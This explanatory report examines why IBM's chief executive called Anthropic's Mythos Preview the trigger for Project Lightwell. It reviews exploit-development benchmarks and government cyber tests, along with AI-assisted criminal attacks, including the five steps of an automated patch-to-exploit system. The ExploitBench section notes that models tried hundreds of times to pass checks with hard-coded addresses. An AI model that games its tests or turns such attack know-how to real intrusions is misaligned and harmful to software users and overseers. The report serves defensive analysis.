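# Why IBM's chief executive named Anthropic's Mythos as the trigger for Project Lightwell

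## What Krishna said and what it was about

On 28 May 2026, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told CNBC that "Mythos was the critical triggering factor on this". He was referring to Project Lightwell, a $5 billion commitment by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat to find and fix security flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Anthropic had announced Mythos, an AI model, on 7 April but had kept it from the general public, largely because it was so good at turning software flaws into working attacks.

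CNBC's *Mythos was the critical trigger for IBM's open-source cybersecurity push, Krishna says* takes its headline from the remark and opens by calling the model "pivotal" to IBM's investment. According to Open Source For You's *IBM Unveils Massive Open Source Cyber Defence Initiative After AI Warning*, Krishna described advanced large language models (AI systems that learn from text and can read and write code) as "remarkably adept at finding vulnerabilities", in proprietary code as much as in open-source code. He expected the banks that had signed up for Lightwell to use the latest tools to find where they had flaws with no fix yet available. He also said the project would complement traditional cybersecurity firms rather than compete with them, because it concentrates on protecting and repairing the software itself.

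Telecom Live's *IBM invests $5 billion to protect open-source software from AI threats* reports that Krishna spoke about models exploiting security gaps as well as finding them. It quotes him directly only on finding them, so the part about exploiting may be a paraphrase.

Krishna called Mythos the trigger for Project Lightwell, which explains why IBM acted when it did but is compatible with IBM having had the means and the motive for years. His explanation also referred to large language models in the plural, so by his own account the underlying problem was wider than one company's product.

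IBM's official announcement was more reserved. IBM (2026) cited Mythos Preview, the model's full name at the time, as evidence that AI was speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. It also credited lessons from Anthropic's security programme and a similar one at OpenAI, but did not use the word "trigger". The causal claim comes from Krishna's interviews, including one the same day for Axios' *IBM launches $5 billion AI push to combat cyber threats* (2026). "Ever since Mythos came out", he told Axios, there had been many conversations with very senior people in the US government, and IBM had proposed something like Lightwell as one possible response. His account roughly places the talks after the model's release and IBM's proposal during those talks, but it does not establish when IBM first had the idea.

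### The companies, the model and Project Glasswing

IBM sells computing systems, software and consulting to large organisations, including governments, banks and telephone companies. Red Hat's business is open-source software. The code is free, and customers pay Red Hat to test it, update it and help when it breaks. Krishna led IBM's $34 billion purchase of Red Hat, according to Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*.

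Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model in the Claude family of language models, made by the San Francisco AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the model's skill at breaking software to its general strength in coding and reasoning. It says that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which reports Anthropic's own tests, gives the model's ability to build complete attacks as a primary reason for that caution.

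Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations instead of releasing it generally, so that they could search their own software, and the open-source code they depended on, for flaws before attackers had anything comparable. It named eleven partners at the launch, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not handle them safely, and wanted defenders to use the time before that happened.

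Krishna's remark can only refer to Mythos Preview. "Mythos" has since become the name of a series, but the next model in it, Mythos 5, came out on 9 June, twelve days after he spoke.

### The vocabulary, in one invented case

Suppose a bank's phone app lets customers deposit cheques by photographing them. The bank's server reads the photographs with a small open-source library, which is ready-made code that other programs use for one job. The library's maintainers, two volunteers working in their spare time, decide what goes into the code and publish new versions. Their project is the upstream, meaning the original that the bank and hundreds of other companies copied.

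Every photograph carries a title. The library sets aside room for 256 characters but never checks the title's length, so a longer title spills into neighbouring memory. The missing check is a vulnerability. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. Here, the bank has an implicit policy that customers may send it pictures but not send commands to its server.

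While the maintainers remain unaware of the flaw, it is a zero-day, since they have had no days in which to fix it. (Usage varies a little. NIST's *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the attack that makes use of an unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic applies "zero-day" to the flaw itself, which is the sense used here.)

Somebody who uploads a photograph with a 10,000-character title will probably crash the server. The crash is a nuisance and shows that the flaw is real, but it doesn't move any money. To get into the accounts, an attacker has to work out exactly which extra characters will make the server follow instructions hidden in them. A file that does this is called an exploit. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns against conflating vulnerability discovery, which is finding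 a weakness, with exploit development, which is building something that takes advantage of it. An attack requires both, while a defender can often manage with discovery alone. A working exploit still helps the defender, because it proves that a suspected flaw is real.

The fix is a patch, in this case a line of code that rejects overlong titles. The maintainers add it upstream and publish a new version, but the bank's server runs the old copy, and stays exposed, until the bank's staff test and install the new one. The same is true of every company that has built the library into its own product. CERT/CC calls these companies "downstream vendors". One missing check in a volunteer project can therefore need fixing in hundreds of places, by people who may not know they use the library.

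Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to write a patch, and publishes the details afterwards. The usual limit is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if one is ready sooner. Many people still call this "responsible" disclosure, as IBM does in its Lightwell announcement. CERT/CC prefers "coordinated" because software makers and the people who found flaws never agreed on who was being irresponsible. The makers blamed finders who published a flaw before a patch existed, and the finders blamed makers who were slow to produce one.

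CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* sets out the roles in this process, including the finder, the reporter who passes on the finding, the vendor who created or maintains the software, and the deployer who has to install the patch. Suppose the bank's own engineers scan their systems with an AI model and find the flaw involving the overlong title. The bank is now finder, reporter and deployer, but the vendor is still two volunteers with other jobs. The bank knows of a hole in its own server and has no patch to install. It can write to the volunteers and wait, or it can write its own patch and maintain a private version of the library from then on. Krishna was describing this situation when he talked about banks looking for flaws that had no patch. IBM is offering Lightwell as a third option, in which the bank reports the flaw to an intermediary that returns a tested fix.

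### Fifty-one days

The public record runs as follows.

- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. IBM is not among the eleven named partners.
- 9 April: IBM (2026) publishes a response to what it calls "the Mythos moment". It accepts that the capabilities are striking and the risks real, and argues that AI, once it becomes critical infrastructure, cannot rest its safety on secrecy.
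- 19 May: IBM (2026) describes itself as a member of Glasswing, in a press release that is mostly about its commercial security products.
- 22 May: Anthropic publishes its first results. With about 50 partners, it has found more than ten thousand flaws that it rates as high or critical in severity.
- 28 May: IBM and Red Hat announce Project Lightwell, and Krishna names Mythos as the trigger.

The first and last dates, both of public announcements, are 51 days apart, but IBM's involvement may have begun before or after the first. The press release of 19 May gives no joining date. It calls the Glasswing work "ongoing" and reports that IBM had already been finding flaws, fixing its own products and sending patches upstream, so IBM must have joined before then. It could have been one of the 40-odd unnamed organisations from the outset, or it could have joined during the following six weeks. The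 timing matters for Krishna's claim because many of Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks before 7 April, and would have seen what it could do well before the public did. If IBM joined in May, it would have had far less time to learn from the model at first hand, and would have been reacting mainly to other people's reports and alarm.

The results Anthropic published on 22 May probably came too late to have prompted the project. They appeared in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update that is the source of the only statistic about Mythos in IBM's announcement, nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. (IBM presented this figure as a count, but Anthropic had projected it from a checked sample.) The update came out only six days before Lightwell, and Reuters' *IBM commits $5 billion to secure open source software* reported that IBM and Red Hat had piloted the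 scheme before the launch with companies including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Visa. Six days is too short to recruit several large financial firms and run pilots with them. If Mythos prompted Lightwell, it did so through the April announcement, IBM's own use of the model, or the worry the model caused among banks and officials.

Anthropic wrote in the update that software security used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws, but was now limited by how quickly they could check, report and patch them. IBM built Lightwell around checking, reporting and patching flaws, which makes Krishna's explanation plausible on its face.

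Whether Krishna's explanation is correct depends first on what Mythos Preview could do that earlier models and tools could not. If the advance was small, or mainly in building attacks, then earlier models and tools were already "remarkably adept at finding vulnerabilities". It also depends on why a model that finds flaws would lead IBM to launch a large paid repair service for open-source code, rather than offer more scanning or stronger defences around the software its customers already run. Finally, it depends on whether IBM, which already earned money from looking after open-source software, would have launched something like Lightwell in 2026 even if Anthropic had announced nothing.

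## How well Mythos found and exploited software flaws

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and at turning them into working attacks. The evidence is much stronger for the claim about attacks. Researchers have had several models build exploits for the same known flaws under similar conditions, and Mythos Preview performed best. The evidence for discovery is mostly bug counts from companies that searched their own code, usually with free use of the model and with better search tools than they'd had a few months earlier.

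### Why an attack needs both

People and models can find flaws by reading code or by fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. As with the bank's photo library, a crash alone doesn't let an attacker break in, and someone who can build exploits still needs a flaw to work on.

Exploiting a flaw also takes different skills from finding one. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym* that most earlier security tests for AI required models to reason about source code. Exploitation requires understanding how a program behaves while it runs, including how its memory is laid out, and getting past the protections in modern systems. One common protection randomizes the memory layout so that attackers can't predict where anything will be.

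Even a skilled attacker often needs more than one flaw. Browsers run each website's code inside a sandbox, a walled-off area that limits damage. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that one flaw with the highest severity rating usually can't compromise Firefox, Mozilla's browser, because an attacker generally has to combine several to get out of the sandbox. A count of severe flaws therefore shows how much repair work there is but is a poor guide to how many attacks are possible.

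Attackers can sometimes skip discovery, because once developers publish a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was. Users who haven't installed the patch are still exposed. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day. The two most informative tests of Mythos Preview both use flaws that already have patches, so they measure almost only exploit development.

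### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and much server software. V8 is hard to exploit, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, although all have patches.

The model receives the vulnerable version of V8, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns to get as far as it can, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one action, such as running a command. Lee and Brumley divide progress into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers. In the first tier, the model only has to make V8 run the faulty code, which is easy with the patch. In the second, it has to make the flawed version misbehave in a way that the patched version doesn't. The third tier requires some control over memory inside V8's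 sandbox, the fourth requires reaching memory outside it, and the fifth ends with V8 running code of the attacker's choice.

Software checks every capability automatically, using random values that change from one round to the next. A model can't pass by announcing that it has succeeded, or by writing in a memory address that happened to work once. (Models tried the latter 429 times in the main runs and got no credit for it.)

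For five of the models, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each one reached a given stage in at least one of three runs. Besides Mythos, they are OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models that Anthropic had released to the public.

| Model | Made the flaw misbehave | Gained control inside the sandbox | Reached outside the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
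|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the models widens from left to right. Mythos Preview triggered about 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, but escaped the sandbox using ten times as many. A test that measured only the first column, as many earlier ones did, would have shown Mythos Preview to be only moderately better.

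Published figures differ because Lee and Brumley ran the test in more than one way. In a second set of runs, the testing software automatically prompted the models to keep going or wrap up, and Mythos Preview reached the top on 16 flaws instead of 18. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic pooled the two sets and got 21, the figure also reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. GPT-5.5 reached the top only through OpenAI's own command-line tool, on one flaw in Lee and Brumley's paper and on two by the time Cheng and colleagues described the public leaderboard a week later.

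Mythos Preview was also expensive, at about $204 per attempt against $51 for GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley doubt that more effort would have let the weaker models catch up, because most of their failures didn't come from running out of turns. They got stuck at the sandbox with very different amounts of their budget left. In one case Mythos Preview carried out an approach that Lee had privately discussed with the developer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw. They had dismissed it as too complicated to work reliably.

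Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, though Lee and Brumley verified the results from the transcripts it sent them. The flaws and some descriptions of how to exploit them are public, so models may have picked up useful techniques in training, even though the random checks prevent copying. Lee and Brumley also warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks, because their test leaves out the work of making an exploit reliable on a machine whose exact software version is unknown, and of hiding from security tools afterwards.

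### ExploitGym

On the second benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead is smaller and less uniform. Wang and colleagues collected 898 flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They gave each model a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but withheld the patch. They also placed a secret string, or flag, where only code with forbidden privileges could read it. The model had two hours to retrieve the flag, and an attempt succeeded only if the model used the flaw it was given rather than an easier one nearby.

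With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and the older GPT-5.4 exploited 54. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Mythos Preview's total was 17% of the full set, but Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of the flaws can lead to a full takeover. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited 25 to 29% of the flaws that were exploitable.

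GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12, and Wang and colleagues regard the kernel as the hardest of the three areas. If flags obtained through any flaw count, the totals are close, at 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. Of these, 69 of Mythos Preview's flags and 90 of GPT-5.5's came through a flaw that the task hadn't identified. Usually the model had noticed a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. This result doesn't favour Mythos Preview on discovery, but it is weak evidence because the models may have known about some old flaws from their training.

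Wang and colleagues then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Most of that lead came from V8, where Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 3. ExploitBench also tests V8 with its defences on, so the two sets of results agree on where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. The ExploitGym results suggest that the lead doesn't extend evenly to other software.

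The two-hour limit may have held Mythos Preview back. In runs with a six-hour limit, it was still adding successes well after two hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had levelled off within the first 30 minutes. Other conditions may have favoured Mythos Preview. It had an extra file of instructions that the other models didn't have, and Anthropic ran its trials. Wang's co-authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although the academic authors designed the benchmark.

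All of these scores are for models with their safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters and used ordinary prompts, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5.

### The UK government's tests

ExploitBench and ExploitGym begin with a known flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also ran capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. In these challenges, a standard form of training for security professionals, the player breaks into a specially prepared system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of those before April 2025.

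Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, but real intrusions involve long sequences of actions across many machines. AISI built two simulated networks to test for that. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on the other network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

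AISI later received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI cautioned that the simulated attacker starts with access to a network that nobody is defending. Much of the usual defensive software is missing, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded from the first round of tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks without human help, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

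The same institute estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend by a wide margin, but AISI's test could barely separate them because its tasks were not hard enough. Even on a deliberately tight computing budget, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time.

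### Seven months ahead, and two versions of Mythos

Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single scale. It then drew a straight line through the progress of the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so its score in April 2026 was one that the earlier pace of progress would have produced in about November. GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

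The two intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, so the index alone doesn't rule out a small gap between the models. The index also isn't independent of the results above, because much of Mythos Preview's lead on it comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated networks. Another large part comes from SCONE-bench, Anthropic's own test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues report that in the latest version of that test, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in simulation and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model. Epoch AI's index is best read as a summary of these tests, with a useful estimate of how far their results depart from the trend.

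Mythos Preview had two versions, which Epoch AI says caused confusion about how it compared with GPT-5.5. One was an early internal version, and the other was a stronger one that Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants on 7 April. Some commentators argued in the spring that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and they were right about the early version, whose scores they had seen. The version that AISI tested first completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as GPT-5.5. The newer version doubled that and also solved the second network.

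A second reason, according to Epoch AI, is that many of the benchmarks first used to compare the models were nearly saturated, so models with very different abilities could get similar scores. The difference became visible in May, when ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared.

### The flaws that Mythos found

Mozilla has published the most detailed account of finding flaws with Mythos Preview. On 21 April it announced in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of the model. An earlier collaboration using Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla later rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Two of the flaws it described publicly had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years, although people and fuzzing tools had been checking the code all that time.

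These were real flaws that Mozilla fixed, so they are better evidence than a list of suspicions. Mozilla normally bases a high severity rating on the kind of memory error a bug produces, without trying to build an exploit, because it prefers to assume that any such error could become dangerous. The 180 flaws rated high were therefore worth fixing urgently, but it is unknown how many could have been used in an attack.

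The jump from 22 to 271 is harder to interpret as a measure of the model, because Mozilla attributes its progress to both better models and much better techniques for using them. After February, its engineers built a system that assigned copies of a model to particular files, had them write and run tests for each suspected bug, and weeded out duplicates. They developed it with Opus 4.6, which they say had already found an impressive number of unknown flaws, and then swapped in Mythos Preview. The 271 therefore came from a new model running in a search system that was only a few months old. But Mythos Preview presumably had fewer easy flaws left to find, because the earlier search had already removed some flaws.

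Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Apart from the 271 found by Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 internally. Roughly a third of those 111, or about 37, came from the same search system running other models. Mythos Preview was clearly responsible for most of the April total, but Mozilla doesn't say how much searching each model did, so nobody can work out which one found more for the same effort.

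Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, offers a fairer comparison of Mythos with other models. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. Cloudflare's own account, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), gives no total but describes running other leading models through the same search system. They found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but fell short in combining them. A typical earlier model would identify an interesting bug, explain well why it mattered, and stop without showing whether anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could link several minor bugs into one serious attack and write code to prove that the attack worked.

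In practice, that proof makes finding real bugs less work. Models asked to find bugs tend to report them even when none exist, and engineers then spend time on findings that "could in theory" be a problem. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview produced fewer of these hedged reports and gave clearer instructions for reproducing the real bugs. Mythos Preview may therefore seem better at discovery partly because it checks its findings by developing exploits. A security team with a fixed number of engineers benefits either way.

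### More flaws, or more searching?

To look for a wider effect, Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had entered in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Entries often appear some time after discovery, so both figures will probably rise.

The timing fits Mythos Preview's arrival very well, but it also fits the arrival of a great deal of money from Project Glasswing's credits and a similar effort at OpenAI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model finds one severe flaw for every $1,000 of searching. A company that spends $10,000 a month finds ten flaws a month. If credits raise its search budget to $36,000 a month, it finds 36 with the same model, provided there is still plenty of unsearched code. On a chart of recorded flaws, that increase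 would look just like the arrival of a model 3.6 times as good.

The model and the money probably both contributed. Separating their effects would require running Mythos Preview and an older model over the same code, with the same tools and budget, and comparing what each found. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark of discovery that was still hard enough for this. The closest was an internal Anthropic test in which models search open-source programs and try to make them crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time, against 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. That is a clear improvement, but much smaller than the gap between the two companies' models at the top of ExploitBench, and the test mixes discovery with the first stage of exploitation. Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects used only Mythos Preview, so it offers no comparison.

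Scans of curl, a small open-source program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, suggest that earlier tools could already find many flaws. Its maintainers had fixed a couple of hundred bugs after searching it with several AI scanners. In May 2026 they received a report from a scan with Mythos Preview that listed five supposed vulnerabilities. They accepted one and rated it low severity. Epoch AI records that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems to a more advanced degree than the earlier tools.

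Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. One scan of one unusually well-tested program doesn't quite support that conclusion, and it can't show whether Mythos Preview would have found the earlier bugs faster or for less money. Still, Firefox makes a useful comparison. Both projects had been through years of testing, but Firefox is far larger, and its developers had been using AI search on a serious scale for only a couple of months, so there was much more left to find. The contrast suggests that Mythos Preview found a good part of its bugs elsewhere because it was the first capable model anyone had run on the code with a large enough budget.

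AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, has made the boldest case against the view that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding them. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), the company took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to other models. All eight detected the main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including a small open model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words).

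However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that AISLE gave the models the relevant part of the code and hints about the type of bug. Recognising a flaw in a few lines that someone has picked out is much easier than finding it in an operating system.

AISLE responded with a second test. Its *System Over Model* (2026) describes a simple program that works through code without hand-picked extracts, and reports that small models using it detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated runs. This partly answers the objection, but AISLE knew the flaw was there, and a scanner that flagged every function would also detect it, so the number of false alarms for each real find matters more. FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some new bugs that the program found, which is better evidence. AISLE also says its commercial system had found 15 recorded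 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, since mid-2025. The company has an obvious interest in concluding that the search system matters more than the model, but Mozilla and Cloudflare, which have no such product to sell against Mythos, also give their search systems much of the credit.

The evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at developing exploits. Several groups measured the gap, mostly with Anthropic's cooperation, and it is largest on the tasks that are hardest to fake. Mythos Preview is also very good at finding flaws. Mozilla considers it as capable as the world's best security researchers, but says it hasn't found anything that an elite human couldn't have. Nobody has established that it was much better at discovery than earlier models given the same budget. Its clearest advantages in discovery are that it raises fewer false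 alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Krishna's praise for models' skill at finding flaws therefore also applies to models that companies could already use before April.

### Later models

Anthropic's next Mythos model, Mythos 5, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two forms of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block dangerous security work, while Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks built by the security company Irregular, Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. On the internal crash-finding test, Mythos 5 scored 80% and Mythos Preview 76.7%.

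Mythos 5.1 then matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's security tests. Anthropic also reports that the model scored well above Claude Opus 5 on nearly all of them, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so the Mythos series still led Anthropic's other models in building exploits. Comparisons with other companies' models are less certain. Irregular told Epoch AI in June that different laboratories' CyScenarioBench scores were comparable, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the page for the newest model, notes that each laboratory's scores come from different tasks. So a small difference between Mythos 5.2 and a rival on that test could reflect the tasks as much as the models.

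## How AI lowers the skill and time an attack needs

In June 2026, soon after Lightwell's launch, Krishna gave a live audience at IBM's Manhattan offices a fuller account, which was more modest about Mythos than the phrase "critical triggering factor" might suggest. In IBM's own use, he told Masters of Scale, "Mythos didn't find anything that other models didn't and couldn't find". He called this the good news. The bad news, he said, was that Mythos was "way easier to use". By his count, IBM has tens of thousands of people who are expert at using models to find flaws and then fixing them, and they could already do this with other models. With Mythos, somebody "with average skills" could do it.

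Governments have been breaking into computer systems for decades. Krishna thought only three or four had really been capable of it, but that AI might raise the number to a couple of dozen. He also expected attacks to come faster. When the host, Bob Safian, raised the risk to smaller companies, Krishna replied that the threshold had come down, "so it's easier to target more". He added that "it is only a matter of time" for anyone who isn't protecting themselves.

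Krishna's concern about Mythos was how many people could use it and how quickly they could act, since by his account it found nothing that IBM's experts couldn't already find.

### Ability, expertise and automation

A new model can change attacks in three ways, which don't have to happen together. It can let the best users carry out harder attacks than before, reduce the expertise a user needs, and do more of the work without a person. As long as somebody has to read the error messages and decide what to try next, people's working hours limit the number of attacks. With fully automated exploitation, software picks a usable flaw, writes the exploit and runs it against a target without anyone approving the steps in between.

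Suppose twenty groups in the world know how to turn the missing length check in the bank's photo library into an exploit that works on a real company's server. If each group needs two weeks to adapt the exploit to a new target, together they can attack ten companies a week.

Then a model appears that builds exploits no better than those groups' best people do, but anyone can use it by describing what they want. Now a thousand groups can attack, and at the same pace they attack 500 companies a week. The same one-line patch still stops the exploit, but a regional bank that was too small to interest any of the original twenty groups may well interest one of the thousand. If the model can also work unattended, so that each group attacks ten companies at once, the total rises to 5,000 a week without anyone becoming more skilled.

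Krishna's claims are about expertise and speed, whereas benchmarks like ExploitBench mostly measure the limit of a model's ability. His good news is incomplete on that measure. Other models may well have found every flaw that Mythos found for IBM, but Mythos Preview built working exploits from flaws on which other models got stuck. Krishna gave no figures for IBM's comparison. IBM was looking for flaws to fix, which often doesn't require a finished exploit, so its staff could have used Mythos for months without seeing its largest advantage over other models. Expert attackers would notice that advantage, and both they and beginners stood to gain from it.

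### Can people with average skills do it?

The most direct evidence for Krishna's claim about skill comes from Anthropic, Mythos's developer. It reports that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. One exploit that the model wrote on its own gave full control of a FreeBSD file server to people who hadn't logged in. To do that, the model had to string together 20 fragments of code already on the server and split the sequence across several network messages, which few programmers could do by hand.

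However, the people in Anthropic's account were professional engineers at the company that built the model. They could presumably tell a real exploit from a plausible fake, and they had colleagues who specialise in security. The account also gives no failure rate, so the overnight successes could be typical or the best of many attempts. It shows that people without security training can sometimes get an exploit from the model, which is less than Krishna claimed.

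On 11 May, 17 days before the Lightwell announcement, Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers, described what SiliconANGLE (2026) calls the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. A flaw in a popular open-source system administration tool let attackers get past two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password. Google's analysts were highly confident that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The code had textbook formatting and included a severity score that the model had made up.

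The group planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but mistakes in how they set it up probably interfered. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they patched it. The case is close to the kind of attack that Krishna described, because a model supplied an exploit for open-source software that the criminals might not have managed to write themselves. Their mistakes also suggest that they didn't know enough to make the exploit work.

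On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, as Otto reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). Almost anyone can now produce something that looks like an exploit, but producing one that works still takes a good model, a knowledgeable user or many attempts. Attempts take little effort, though, and defenders have to assume that a few of the hundreds work.

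Ability that was rare in spring had become easier for experts to get by October. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test clients' security, used a publicly available OpenAI model to build an attack on Chrome in six days. The attack combined three flaws to run code on the victim's Windows computer. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) calls it a $250,000 exploit. Google has fixed all three flaws. XBOW's staff break into software for a living, so their success fits Krishna's remark that experts didn't need Mythos, but it doesn't show what a person of average skill could do with the same model.

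### From assistance to automation

Google's analysts have reported on attackers' use of AI several times this year, and their judgement has changed. In late April, Google's Sandra Joyce said that AI was reducing the technical skill attackers need, but that mass attacks run entirely by AI agents were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). An agent is a model that can use tools and take a series of steps towards a goal.

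By September the same analysts had seen agents do much more of the work. In one case attackers used them to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the whole operation took less than six hours. However, eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* describes agents coordinating parts of attacks under human direction, and Google had not yet seen a complete attack run without people directing it.

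That changed in November. Google's analysts found a system on an exposed server belonging to attackers and named it "exploit_agent". Otto and Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describe how it works:

1. The system watches for new patches to widely used web software.
2. When a patch appears, its agents compare the code before and after.
3. They infer from the difference what the flaw was.
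4. They write an exploit for it.
5. The system runs the exploit against targets automatically.

The same server held data taken from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an attacker send commands to a hacked website. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers. The victims appeared to be mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google attributes the system to Russian speakers because of comments in its code, but has not named a group or a government.

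Google believes this was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish with no person involved. Somebody still built the system and paid for the models. Its settings file includes a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter access keys there and "not in the chat", which seems meant for someone who didn't write the code. If so, the system may be an example of experts packaging their skill for other people to use, though a model could equally have written the comment.

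Because exploit_agent starts from a patch, it can skip the search for an unknown flaw. Riley reports that Google's analysts think this may make exploiting flaws that already have patches a better use of attackers' effort than looking for zero-days.

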